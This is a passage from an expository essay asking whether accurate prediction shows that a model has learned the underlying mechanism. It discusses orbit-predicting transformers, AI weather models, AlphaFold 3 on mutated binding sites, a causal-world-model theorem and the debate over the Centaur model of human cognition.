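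These conditions are sufficient, but weaker ones are sometimes enough. A calculation can show whether there are enough cases, but not whether they are independent draws from one source. The condition in the last row is also hard to meet. By one estimate, about 20% of ImageNet images could reasonably have more than one label, but the test accepts only one, so it counts some sensible answers as errors. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet scores support claims about which models classify images better, but give much weaker support to claims about how often a model will be right.

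Researchers who claim that a model generalises should specify which new cases they mean, and test it on data that differ from the training data in the same way as those cases. For a hospital model, this means testing on data from several hospitals that contributed nothing to training, and retraining with different random seeds to check whether its success there was luck. If the new cases vary along a scale, such as temperature, a single average is not enough, because it will hide an error that grows towards the extreme.

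Researchers can't test a model on record-breaking heat that hasn't happened yet, but they can imitate the situation by removing the hottest events from the training data, retraining the model, and measuring how its error on those events changes as they get hotter. In an earlier experiment of this kind, FourCastNet, another AI weather model, forecast tropical cyclones much better when its training data included such storms. If a model's error stayed level across the removed range, that would be good evidence that it can forecast somewhat beyond its training data. To trust it beyond the actual record, researchers would also need reason to think that hotter weather still works in the same way.

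## Does accurate prediction show that a model has found the mechanism?

Two weather models could be equally accurate on ordinary days even if one had learned the physics of the atmosphere and the other only which weather usually follows which. Only the first would have some basis for forecasting record-breaking heat. This difference is simpler to look for in planetary orbits, because physicists know the law and a computer can generate any number of orbits. In the history of astronomy, Kepler's ellipses predicted the planets' positions very well before Newton found the force that explains the ellipses and much else.

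### An orbit predictor without a force law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that learns to predict planets' orbits, as Kepler's laws do, also learns the Newtonian mechanics that explains them. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets. The network learned to predict the planets' next positions from their earlier ones. Its predictions on new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the last position.

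To find out whether the network had also learned Newton's mechanics, they developed an "inductive bias probe". It checks whether a network tends to extrapolate with functions that a proposed law would allow. The probe has four steps.

1. The researcher proposes a law and lists the quantities that, according to the law, determine what happens next. These make up the state. For a planet and its star, they are the masses, the relative position and the relative velocity.
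2. The researcher generates many small data sets in which the output is some function of the state. For the orbits there were 100 data sets of 100 examples, and each output was a linear function of the state.
3. The researcher trains a separate copy of the network further on each data set.
4. All the copies then receive the same new inputs. If the network's inductive bias matches the law, inputs with similar states should get similar outputs from each copy, and inputs with different states should usually get different ones.

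Many functions of the state agree with 100 examples, so no single output is the right answer here. Vafa and colleagues therefore compared the pattern of outputs across all the copies with that of an "oracle", a simple method that receives the true state as input. The orbit network did badly, often giving similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for very similar ones.

A more direct test had the same result. The researchers trained the network further to output the gravitational force on each planet, using the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our own solar system. Its forces at the other points were poor. They then trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and applied symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that matches a set of numbers. Newton's law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r². From five samples of the network's outputs,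 the search produced five different formulas, including these two:

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

From the oracle's outputs, it recovered Newton's law every time.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. This goes beyond the evidence, because a single network produced all the outputs and the samples were random draws from the same test orbits. Five unrelated formulas more probably mean that no short formula describes the outputs well. The oracle also had an easier task because it received the masses, whereas the network had to work from positions. A planet's path reveals almost nothing about its mass, since light and heavy planets follow the same orbit around a given star. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two points from each test orbit in the force training, so that only the distance changed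 between those points and the rest of the orbit, but the network still failed to reproduce the inverse-square law.

They also gave three language models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3, ten force values for each of five orbits. Most of the results were poor. The prompt did not identify the numbers as forces, and the models are now old, so this is weak evidence about what current language models can do.

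Experiments with the board game Othello suggest why prediction can succeed without the right state. A transformer trained on records of games chose a legal next move 99.9% of the time, but on the probe it often treated different boards alike, especially boards that allowed the same next moves. When the researchers trained a network to reconstruct the board, it often got the pieces wrong but the set of legal moves right. Training to predict the next move rewards a network for telling two boards apart only if the difference affects that move. The transformer still learned something about the board from this training. When the researchers trained it further to identify which player had more pieces, it was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one that had not first learned to predict moves.

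### Ellipses or forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure on orbits to the network's design and changed three things.

The first difference was how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so at the start of training two neighbouring bins were as unrelated as two distant ones. The network learned the layout of space only roughly. The best linear formula for recovering a coordinate from the network's internal code for its bin had an R² of 0.86. Gravity depends on distance, which is hard to calculate from imprecise positions. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numerical coordinates instead.

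Numerical coordinates made the predictions less stable. When a network's outputs become its next inputs, small errors accumulate, and the predicted planet may fall into the sun or fly off to infinity. The second change added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to correct such errors. With the right amount of noise, numerical coordinates gave better predictions than bins at every training set size.

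The last change limited how many past positions the network could use. Liu and colleagues then applied linear probes, which test whether a weighted sum of the network's internal activity matches a given quantity. They looked for the components and strength of the force, and for the quantities that define an ellipse, such as the lengths of its axes.

| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
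|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Given 100 positions, the network seems to fit an ellipse to the whole path and continue it, as Kepler might have done, but given two, it seems to calculate a force.

So a general-purpose network can represent forces without anyone programming Newton's law into it. But the limit of two positions does much of the work, and Liu and colleagues chose it because they knew the form of that law. For a short interval Δt,

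next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (Δt)² × acceleration

The first two terms on the right continue the motion in a straight line at constant speed. To predict a curved path accurately, a network given only two positions must therefore calculate something close to the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. The method would also fail on Vafa and colleagues' data, because two positions determine a planet's velocity but not the mass of its star, and those masses varied by a factor of ten. Liu and colleagues gave every orbit a sun of the same mass, so their network could learn one acceleration for each position.

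The network with the longer memory also predicted better, so choosing by prediction error would have favoured the network that represented ellipses over the one that represented forces. Liu and colleagues' results therefore explain part of the earlier failure but support its main lesson, that accurate prediction does not determine which mechanism a model represents. Myrvold and Harper read Newton as also requiring more of his law than accurate predictions of position.

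Liu argues in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* that a model based on ellipses is also a model of the world. People can predict where a ball will land without solving Newton's equations, and several models may do equally well if their only task is to continue an orbit. More varied tasks would distinguish between them, because ellipses don't help predict chaotic motion, to which Newton's laws still apply.

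Liu is right that the ellipses are real features of the orbits, and an astronomer who only wants next year's positions needs nothing more. But the ellipses do not show how an orbit would change if something disturbed it. If a collision increased the earth's speed by 10% without changing its direction, Newton's law would put the earth in an orbit that reached 1.53 AU from the sun and took 1.42 years. A model that continued the old ellipse would have the earth return to the site of the collision after one year, whereas a model that had learned the sun's force would need only two positions from after the collision to calculate the new path. Liu and colleagues speculate that force-based models will cope better with unfamiliar cases.

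### Disturbing a simulated atmosphere

Researchers can disturb the starting conditions of a weather model, which they cannot do with the real atmosphere, and check whether the effects spread as physics implies. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, did this with Pangu-Weather. They first adjusted the model so that average conditions for the season stayed constant from one step to the next, so any change had to come from the disturbance. These averages were smoother than the weather on any day in the training data. The effects of a local disturbance spread outwards at realistic speeds, although Hakim and Masanam had expected them to reach the whole globe at once because nothing in the training prevented it.

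In one experiment, researchers added an area of low pressure about five kilometres above the North Pacific to the model's starting conditions, without the winds that normally accompany one. After an hour, air was moving towards the low at about 5 metres per second. Over the next five hours, the wind turned clockwise until it blew almost parallel to the lines of equal pressure, as the earth's rotation should make it. In another experiment, areas of low pressure over the tropical Atlantic grew into hurricanes only if the pressure at the start was at least about 5 hPa below normal. When the researchers repeated one run without water vapour, a low that had previously grown rapidly died out instead.

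These experiments are better evidence of learned physics than a forecast score, because Hakim and Masanam set the conditions themselves. But the comparison was mostly qualitative, and they did not run the same disturbances through a physics-based model.

Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025), in *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, made that comparison for a single storm, Xynthia, which hit Europe in 2010. They calculated how a tiny change in each starting value of an AI model, SFNO, would alter the energy of the winds over the Bay of Biscay 36 hours later. Their maps closely resembled those from an earlier study with a physics-based model. Both showed that the winds depended most on a narrow filament of moist air stretching from near the Azores towards Portugal. When the researchers changed the starting conditions as the maps indicated, the forecast storm strengthened,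 and the opposite changes weakened it.

SFNO also linked the surface winds to conditions high in the atmosphere, though the researchers knew of no physical reason for the link, and it relied unusually heavily on one variable, the height of the pressure surfaces. Its training data included Xynthia, but Baño-Medina and colleagues think this hardly matters because the storm made up only 0.01% of the samples. They are probably right, but a study of one storm cannot show how common such false links are.

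In the real atmosphere, very small disturbances can grow until they change the weather far away, which is known as the butterfly effect. *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather strongly damps small random disturbances in its first step, and cites earlier work that found no butterfly effect in the model. The same model can therefore respond realistically to a large, organised disturbance but not to a tiny random one.

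### Physical structure in ordinary forecasts

Other researchers look for physics in the forecasts themselves. *ExtremePhysBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines forecasts of 820 heatwaves, cold spells, rainstorms and tropical cyclones from 2022 to 2025. It uses 25 measures that combine several variables, such as how much moisture the wind carries into a region. Each measure is calculated from both the forecast and ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, and the difference is converted into a score out of 100.

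Models with smaller ordinary errors generally had better physics scores, with a rank correlation of 0.89 across the seven systems and 0.70 for tropical cyclones alone. There were exceptions. For the cyclone Meari, the errors of Pangu-Weather and GraphCast differed by at most 10% on each of 15 ordinary measures, but their physics scores differed by 9.5 points. In one heatwave, Aurora's ordinary errors were 26% larger than those of FourCastNet 3, but Aurora had the higher physics score, 59 compared with 46.

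All six AI models scored higher than GFS, the physics-based American system, with overall scores of 36 to 46 against 27. These scores do not mean that the AI models contain more physics. The AI models started from ERA5 data, which Wang and colleagues also used as the standard for judging the forecasts. When they judged GFS against its own analyses instead, its score rose to 30. The benchmark can detect a forecast whose parts are inconsistent with one another, but a forecast that matched the real weather exactly would score 100 however the model had produced it, so a high score is not evidence that a model has found the right mechanism.

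Such mismatches occur in AI weather models. Rice University's *AI weather models show promise for hurricane forecasts* describes simulated storms that look realistic but depart from the expected balance between wind and pressure, particularly near the centre. *Evaluating the skill of AI and physics-based models* reports that two AI models forecast surface winds at least as well as a physics-based system for the storms that hit Britain in February 2020. However, the AI models' errors in physically linked variables were less closely correlated than the physics-based system's. If a physically consistent model makes a storm too weak, its winds should also be too weak.

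Lassen, Thomson and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity Through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations*, tested how well models reproduce the way one condition leads to another in the stratospheric circulation around the Arctic. They used 46 winters of ERA5 data to identify 672 combinations of earlier conditions that helped predict how this circulation would change. They then checked whether three AI models, started from the same conditions, produced the same average changes. The table gives errors for forecasts six to ten days ahead.

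| Model | Average temperature error (°C) | Error in the average change of the circulation |
|---|---|---|
| FengWu | 1.76 | 0.15 |
| Pangu-Weather | 2.17 | 0.09 |
| GraphCast | 2.29 | 0.17 |

FengWu forecast the temperature best, but Pangu-Weather came closest to how the circulation actually developed. Lassen and colleagues stress that the relationships they found are predictive and need not be causal. They also prove that a model can pass any incomplete set of physical checks and still have the wrong dynamics. In planetary motion, for example, a force that falls as 1/r² and one that falls as 1/r both conserve energy and angular momentum, so checking those two quantities could not show which force a model had learned.

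### Binding sites that no longer bind

Models of proteins have done worse when researchers changed their inputs. Many drugs work by attaching to a particular site on a protein, and AlphaFold 3 and similar models predict where a small molecule will attach. Given the location of the site, AlphaFold 3 places the molecule correctly in over 93% of test cases, compared with about 60% for a traditional physics-based program. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested whether four such models respond correctly when the site changes.

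Masters and colleagues' main example was ATP, the molecule that supplies energy in cells, attached to the protein CDK2. ATP is negatively charged, and positively charged amino acids help hold it in place. They replaced all 11 amino acids whose side chains touch ATP. One version used glycine, which has almost no side chain, another used the bulky phenylalanine, and a third used amino acids as unlike the originals as possible. As a check, they ran physics simulations of each version.

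| Binding site | Probability that ATP is bound in the simulation |
|---|---|
| Original | 61% |
| Replaced with glycine | 42% |
| Replaced with phenylalanine | 0% |
| Replaced with dissimilar amino acids | 0% |

All four models left ATP in the site after the change to glycine. This is only weak evidence against the models, because ATP was still bound 42% of the time in the simulation. The other two changes gave stronger evidence against them. When phenylalanine filled the site, two of the models still placed ATP entirely inside it, and several predictions had overlapping atoms. With the dissimilar amino acids, the models again put ATP in its original position.

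Three of the models behaved similarly on MEK1 with an attached inhibitor, a structure that was not in their training data. Masters and colleagues also made the same kinds of changes to 285 complexes and ran them through AlphaFold 3. Of the model's high-confidence predictions, 78% were correct for the original proteins, and between 42% and 52% still had the molecule in its original position after the changes. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* reports a similar lack of response in tests that changed up to 70% of the amino acids in 200 proteins.

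The models did respond to some changes. When Masters and colleagues replaced ATP's negatively charged part with groups carrying three positive charges, AlphaFold 3 and one other model moved the molecule partly out of the site, while the other two hardly moved it. When the researchers blocked the places where a sugar forms bonds with its protein, one model moved the sugar away at once and AlphaFold 3 did so gradually.

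Part of the explanation is that most of the models look up related proteins and known structures, and this search will probably return the same results after a dozen changes to a long sequence. The models' success on ordinary proteins therefore depends partly on resemblance to known cases, which no longer helps when the changes destroy the site. Masters and colleagues judged the predictions against simulations and chemical knowledge and did not make the altered proteins in a laboratory. But their conclusion about the crowded sites does not depend on fine details of the simulation, because two atoms cannot occupy the same space.

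### When good performance requires a causal model

However, success under enough different conditions does require causal knowledge, as Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024). They considered an agent that makes a decision and receives a payoff, which depends on the decision and on variables in the world. The agent's regret is the difference between the best expected payoff available and the one it achieves. If its regret is low under a large enough set of interventions on those variables, one can work out an approximate causal model from its decisions. This model shows which of the variables relevant to the payoff cause which others, and with what probabilities. The errors in the model shrink to zero as the regret does.

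The barometer illustrates the idea of the proof. Suppose a gambler wins 1 for betting correctly on storm or calm. An experimenter sets the dial to "low" with probability q and otherwise creates a storm. (The interventions do not have to be practical.) If p is the chance of a storm when someone sets the dial to "low", the overall chance of a storm is

qp + (1 − q)

A perfect gambler who knows q will switch from "storm" to "calm" when the chance of a storm falls below one half, which happens at q = 1/(2(1 − p)). If the gambler switches at q = 0.714, then p must be 0.3. If the gambler still switches at 0.714 when the experimenter sets the dial to "high", the dial makes no difference to storms. If the experimenter sets the air pressure instead, the gambler never switches when the pressure is low, because a storm always follows, and switches at 0.5 when it is high. We can therefore tell from the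 bets that air pressure causes storms and the dial does not. A gambler with a regret of up to 0.02 might switch a little early or late, but we could still work out p to within about 0.015.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The agent's decision affects the payoff but not the variables. This suits a weather forecaster better than a doctor, whose treatment changes the patient.
- The best decision depends on how the world is. Someone who should stay at home whatever the weather can have zero regret and know nothing about storms.
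- The agent knows which intervention has taken place and can adjust its decision.
- The interventions cover all the variables that matter to the payoff, and include random mixtures like the one in the example.
- No exact coincidences hide a cause, such as two effects that cancel perfectly. The theorem covers almost all cases but not these.

Ordinary held-out testing meets the first two conditions in many problems, but it does not include the interventions. The barometer rule has no regret on cases where nobody has touched the dial. Testing at a second hospital or in another year adds only one more setting, far fewer than the theorem requires. An average score also allows large errors on rare cases, whereas the theorem requires low regret under every intervention in the set. The theorem therefore does not imply that AlphaFold 3 or Pangu-Weather has learned a causal model. It also describes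 what could be inferred from an agent's decisions, and does not show that training for accuracy will produce such an agent.

The theorem may still help explain why the weather models did better than the protein models. Decades of weather records contain local disturbances of many sizes in many places, and what followed each one. A model that predicts all these outcomes well has fewer ways to be wrong about how disturbances spread. Known structures of proteins with attached molecules mostly show the molecules where they do bind, so a model can do well on them without learning what would prevent binding.

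The errors on record-breaking heat suggest that even weather data have too little variety at the extremes. Sun (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out of distribution gray swan tropical cyclones*, reports that a model trained without the strongest cyclones could not forecast them, but had more success applying what it had learned from strong storms in one region to another. The physics of a strong storm is much the same in both regions, so a model can learn it in one and use it in the other, but this model could not learn it from weaker storms alone.

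### What would settle the question for a given model

A test for a mechanism has to use cases where the proposed mechanism and its rivals imply different outcomes. For the orbit networks, researchers could change a planet's speed halfway through its orbit, or change the mass of the star, and compare the predicted paths with Newton's. For weather models, they could run the same disturbances through an AI model and several physics-based ones, as Hakim and Masanam suggest, and gradually shrink the disturbances to see where the responses diverge. They should choose the changes independently of the model's training, because a network trained on one kind of disturbance may have learned only that kind.

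For proteins, biochemists would have to make some of the altered versions and measure whether the molecule still binds. Many of the changes should leave binding intact, because otherwise a model that predicted "no binding" for every unfamiliar protein would score very well. Vafa and colleagues' probe guards against a similar problem by checking both that a network treats equivalent states alike and that it distinguishes different ones.

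Correct responses would show that a model captures what depends on what, but not how it calculates the answer. Linear probes do not show this either, because a network may contain information it never uses. Researchers could instead alter the internal quantity that matches the force in Liu and colleagues' network and check whether the predicted path bends by the right amount. If it did, the network would be using the force to make its predictions. But every orbit in its training had a sun of the same mass, so this test would establish only how that sun attracts a planet, not how the attraction depends on mass.

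## Does a model that predicts human choices explain them?

Physicists know the law behind planetary orbits, so Vafa and colleagues could compare what their network had learned with that law. Psychologists have no such law for human choices, and they disagree about what to conclude when a network predicts those choices better than any theory. Much of the argument concerns Centaur, a model that *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) presented as a step towards a unified theory of the mind.

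### How Centaur works

Binz and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 70B, a language model with about 70 billion parameters that Meta had trained on text. They assembled Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychological experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. The tasks included choosing between slot machines and memorising lists of words. They wrote out each participant's session in English, including the instructions, every choice and its result, and then trained the model further to predict only the choices. They kept Llama's own parameters fixed and added roughly 100 million new ones, 0.15% of the original number.

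Centaur gives a probability to each response a person might make next. Its score over T choices is the average negative log-likelihood:

−(1/T) Σ log p(choice made)

The logarithm is natural, and lower scores are better. Guessing between two options scores 0.69, and a score of 0.44 means the model typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64%.

The researchers trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the other 10%. They compared it with Llama and with 14 existing cognitive and statistical models, each designed for particular kinds of task. Centaur beat these specialised models in all but one experiment. The researchers then tested Centaur on experiments that were not in Psych-101.

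| Test | What was new | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psych-101 | The participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Two-step task | The cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Maggie's farm | A third option in a gambling task | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | The whole type of problem | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

In the two-step task, a person picks one of two rockets, each of which usually flies to a particular planet, and then picks one of two aliens who may give them treasure. Each alien's chance of giving treasure changes slowly, so the person has to keep learning. The new version replaced the rockets with magic carpets but kept the task's structure.

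The last row is less impressive than the others. The reasoning problems came from the Law School Admission Test, whose questions normally have five possible answers. A model that gave all five the same probability would score 1.61, so Centaur's lead over Llama doesn't show that it predicted people's answers well.

The comparison also put the specialised models at a disadvantage. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out that psychologists usually fit such models to each person separately. Binz and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to everybody, while Centaur's predictions could adjust to a person's earlier choices. For Maggie's farm, the specialised model had to use parameters from a task with two options, and its score of 0.98 is not much better than the 1.10 from guessing among three.

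Centaur was also tested on behaviour that is not human. In an earlier study, people watching economic games predicted human players' moves well but struggled to predict those of an artificial agent with matching statistics. Centaur showed the same pattern, with 64% of its predictions correct for human players and 35% for artificial ones. Binz told The New York Times (2025) that this meant the model had captured something important about human cognition. The result at least shows that Centaur does not predict all behaviour equally well.

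### From Centaur to a better strategy model

Binz and colleagues argue from Centaur's scores, but they also used the model to improve a theory that people can read. In the experiment they used as an example, people chose between two products after seeing which of four experts had rated each one positively. The experts' known reliability ranged from 90% down to 60%.

The researchers first asked DeepSeek-R1, a language model, to describe how the participants were choosing. One answer was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and follow the most reliable expert if there is a tie. As a formal model, this strategy fitted the choices better than the three strategies considered in the original study. It scored 181.7 on Akaike's criterion, where lower is better, but Centaur scored 72.5, so the strategy missed a good deal of regularity in the choices.

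To find it, they looked at the ten choices where Centaur most outperformed the strategy. This works better than looking at the strategy's worst errors, many of which may be noise that no theory could predict. If Centaur predicts a choice well and the strategy does not, the choice follows a pattern that a theory could capture.

In one of the choices they examined, the experts with 90% and 60% reliability favoured product A, and those with 80%, 70% and 60% favoured product B. The strategy says B, by three ratings to two, but the participant chose A. In all the cases they inspected, people had sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. The researchers therefore replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of two rules. One counts positive ratings equally, and the other gives the experts weights of 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛ in order of reliability. If the second rule has a share σ of the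 influence, the products' values are

A: 1.125σ + 2(1 − σ) and B: 0.875σ + 3(1 − σ)

so a person with σ above 0.8 will tend to choose A. The revised model scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur.

On the interventionist account of explanation, the revised strategy is a candidate explanation because it implies what would happen if something changed. For example, if an experimenter swapped the reliability of two experts, their influence on people's choices should swap too. Researchers used Centaur to find this strategy, but the model itself contains no statement of it. They compared the models on the same participants whose choices had led them to revise the strategy, which is the main weakness of the example. Akaike's penalty accounts for the extra parameter but not for the search that led to it, so the revised model still needs to be tested on new people.

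Other work suggests that readable models can often match Centaur. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) reports on GeCCo, a method developed by members of the Centaur team in which a language model writes cognitive models as short computer programs. These programs matched or outperformed both Centaur and the best models written by hand. This supports the hope that a model can be both highly accurate and readable as a theory, but it also raises the question of how much Centaur adds to the search for such models.

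### Predicting choices without knowing the task

Several critics suspect that Centaur scores well for reasons that have little to do with the psychology of each task. Suppose a person repeats their previous choice 80% of the time. A forecaster who knows only this, and not what the choices are about, will score 0.50, far better than the 0.69 for guessing (lower is better).

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this on the four tasks where Centaur had done best. They deleted the instructions in one condition, deleted everything except the choices in another, and replaced the instructions with an order always to answer "J" in the third. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading, and on two of the four when given only the choices. It did worse in every condition than with the original text,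 so it makes some use of the context.

Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not really understand instructions. The order to answer "J" is weak evidence for this. The text after it recorded a person who was plainly not obeying, and a good forecaster would give more weight to the person's behaviour than to the instructions. The condition with only the choices is more informative. If a model can beat a theory of a task without any information about the task, its score does not measure how well it represents the way people do that task.

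Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, reached a similar result and also tried the reverse, removing the history of choices. Centaur then fell behind the specialised models on some tasks. Binz and colleagues' own analysis supports these findings. For two experiments, they could estimate a limit on how well people's choices can be predicted when each is considered separately. Centaur exceeded this limit when it was given the earlier choices, which the estimate ignored. When it had to predict each choice separately, it reached only about half the limit, roughly matching the specialised models.

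People do tend to repeat or alternate their choices, and a complete account of their behaviour should include these habits. But most of these experiments were designed to study something else, such as how people learn from rewards.

### Running the model on its own

A model can predict each of a person's choices from their earlier ones and still behave quite unlike a person when it makes the choices itself. Namazova and colleagues illustrate this with two slot machines. One pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and halfway through the rates swap. The rule "repeat the last choice" correctly predicts what a person will do on most trials. But when the rule plays by itself, it tends to stay with its first machine even after the swap, whereas people notice the change after several trials and switch.

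They then let Centaur play alone. Although it predicted simulated learners' choices better than Llama did, it responded less strongly to the swap than Llama, and in some runs it never changed machines. In the horizon task, people explore more when they have more turns left in which to use what they find. Centaur did not reproduce this effect, although the task was in its training data. It also made far more errors than people in the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which requires discovering a hidden rule and noticing when it changes.

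Binz and colleagues had anticipated this kind of objection. They called such runs a much stronger test than predicting the next choice, and reported that Centaur passed. In their simulations of the horizon task, it earned about as many points as people did (an average of 54.1 compared with 52.8) and explored uncertain options to a similar degree. But a model can match people on both measures without exploring more when more turns are left, which is the effect Namazova and colleagues measured. Their measure is more relevant to theory because psychologists designed the task to reveal that effect.

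### Severe tests and missing mechanisms

In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues (2025) praise Psych-101 but criticise Centaur. They argue that Binz and colleagues never put it through severe tests, which a wrong model would probably fail, so nobody knows whether it reproduces many of the effects that matter to psychological theory. They also report that it behaves in wildly implausible ways when given absurd instructions or simple changes to an experiment, because it lacks the basic limits of human minds. Its short-term memory and reaction times were very different from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. Bowers and colleagues also argue that even a model that passed all these tests might give no theoretical insight.

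The evidence about simple changes is the most damaging, because an explanation should get the effects of such changes right. The last criticism seems too strong. If Centaur did respond to every manipulation as people do, researchers could use it to learn which features of a situation affect people's choices, and could test far more manipulations on it than on volunteers. That would teach them something useful about causes, even if they still didn't know how the mind produces the effects.

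This will not satisfy psychologists who want a theory to describe those inner processes. *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) argues that any theory of cognition must be founded on mechanism, and that Centaur is heading towards a model of behaviour without cognition. The paper compares it with Soar and ACT-R, two long-established computer models of the mind built from explicit parts such as memory stores. No serious theory of this kind allows memories to become easier to recall as time passes, or long word lists to be easier to remember than short ones. Orr and colleagues think Centaur could reproduce either pattern.

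This objection applies to the method more than to the finished model. The finished Centaur rules out some behaviour, as its 35% accuracy on artificial players shows. But if people had behaved differently, the same training would probably have produced a model that fitted them just as well. So Roberts and Pashler's point about flexible theories applies. Centaur's good fit does not support any claim about how minds work, because its builders made no claim about minds that the data could have contradicted.

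### General-purpose models on the two-step task

In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) tried to show that Centaur's results are not special. They gave five general-purpose language models, none trained on Psych-101, a description of the two-step task and a file of possible rewards. They asked each model for every decision 150 times and used the share of matching answers as its probability.

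| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.51 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.58 |
| Specialised model | 0.61 |
| Guessing | 0.69 |

The difference between Centaur and Llama 4 Maverick was not statistically significant, but this doesn't show that they perform equally well. Da Pelo and colleagues had to guess at the spread of Centaur's scores and estimated probabilities differently, and they call the comparison approximate. A larger problem is that the file listed which aliens would give treasure on the current trial, which participants could not know. When the researchers removed it, Llama 4 Maverick's score rose to 0.67 and GPT-5.1's to 0.69, about as poor as guessing.

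The study therefore does not show that ordinary language models can do what Centaur does, but it does show that a system can predict people's choices well without using a human method. Systems that could look up the rewards predicted the choices better than a theory of how people learn about rewards, although no participant could have chosen that way.

Da Pelo and colleagues also compared Centaur with four requirements drawn from theories of human learning. They credited it only with keeping earlier events available. It failed the requirement of limited memory, which agrees with Bowers's findings. They also marked it down because its parameters do not change during a task. This criticism is more debatable, since Centaur can still adapt to rewards described earlier in its input.

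Brain scans have not settled the question. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's internal activity predicted people's brain activity better than Llama's did, and took this as a sign of closer alignment. Da Pelo and colleagues had general-purpose models write down brain activity for 14 regions, and the pattern across regions had an average correlation of up to 0.93 with real scans. But their instructions included a sample pattern, which they accept the models may have partly copied. The experiment shows that a high correlation of this kind is easy to obtain, but it is not comparable with Centaur's result, which came from a different method.

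### How Centaur's authors have replied

Binz has conceded part of the criticism. When The New York Times suggested to him that cognitive science aims at understanding, he agreed that Centaur does not yet point to a new theory of the mind, "at least not out of the box". He hopes it can serve as a benchmark for new theories. The team had already moderated its claims. Orr and colleagues note that an early version of the paper called Centaur the first true unified model of human cognition, but the published version mentions the idea only in its conclusion and makes no strong claim.

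The published paper also answers critics in advance by pointing to the breadth of its tests. Psychologists had once proposed a "cognitive decathlon" of ten experiments for comparing general models, and Binz and colleagues say Centaur won the equivalent of 16 such decathlons. This is a good reply to anyone who doubts that Centaur predicts well across many tasks, but not to critics who think the score measures the wrong thing, because all the contests used the same kind of score. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that Binz and colleagues had not responded to its questions about Liu and Ding's findings by the time it published.

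### Completeness and restrictiveness

Binz's suggestion that Centaur could be a benchmark has a precise form. Drew Fudenberg, Jon Kleinberg, Annie Liang and Sendhil Mullainathan proposed in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models* (2022) that researchers judge a theory by how much of the predictable part of behaviour it captures. They defined its completeness as

(error of guessing − error of theory) / (error of guessing − error of best predictor)

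If guessing has an error of 0.50, the theory 0.40 and the best predictor 0.38, the theory has removed 0.10 of a possible 0.12, so its completeness is 83%. Most of the theory's 0.40 error is noise that nobody could have predicted from the same information, so the error alone makes the theory look worse than it is.

Researchers can also use completeness to decide what to do next. If it is low, a better theory could capture more of the patterns in the available information. If it is high but the errors are still large, a new theory using the same information won't help much, and researchers should look for other causes to measure.

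In the magic-carpet version of the two-step task, for example, guessing scores 0.69, the specialised model 0.61 and Centaur 0.51, which gives the specialised model a completeness of about 45%. Its parameters came from the spaceship version. Da Pelo and colleagues re-estimated them from people who had done the magic-carpet task and tested the model on others who had done it. The score fell to 0.59, which raises completeness to about 57%, so part of what looked like a defect in the theory came from the choice of parameters.

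This calculation uses Centaur only to estimate how predictable the choices are, so nobody has to understand how it works or believe that it resembles a mind. Centaur does not count as a theory here, because the model that sets the standard has a completeness of 100% by definition. As the expert ratings example shows, researchers can also use it to identify the particular choices that a theory should have predicted.

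A theory's completeness depends on the predictor it is compared with. If someone found a better predictor, with an error of 0.35, the completeness of the theory in the first example would fall from 83% to 67%. The predictor must also have the same information as the theory. The models that could look up the rewards would set a standard that no theory of learning could reach without looking them up too. Centaur raises a milder version of this problem, because some of its advantage comes from long habits in people's choices that a theory of reward learning was not designed to cover. A fairer comparison would hide those habits from Centaur or add them to the theory.

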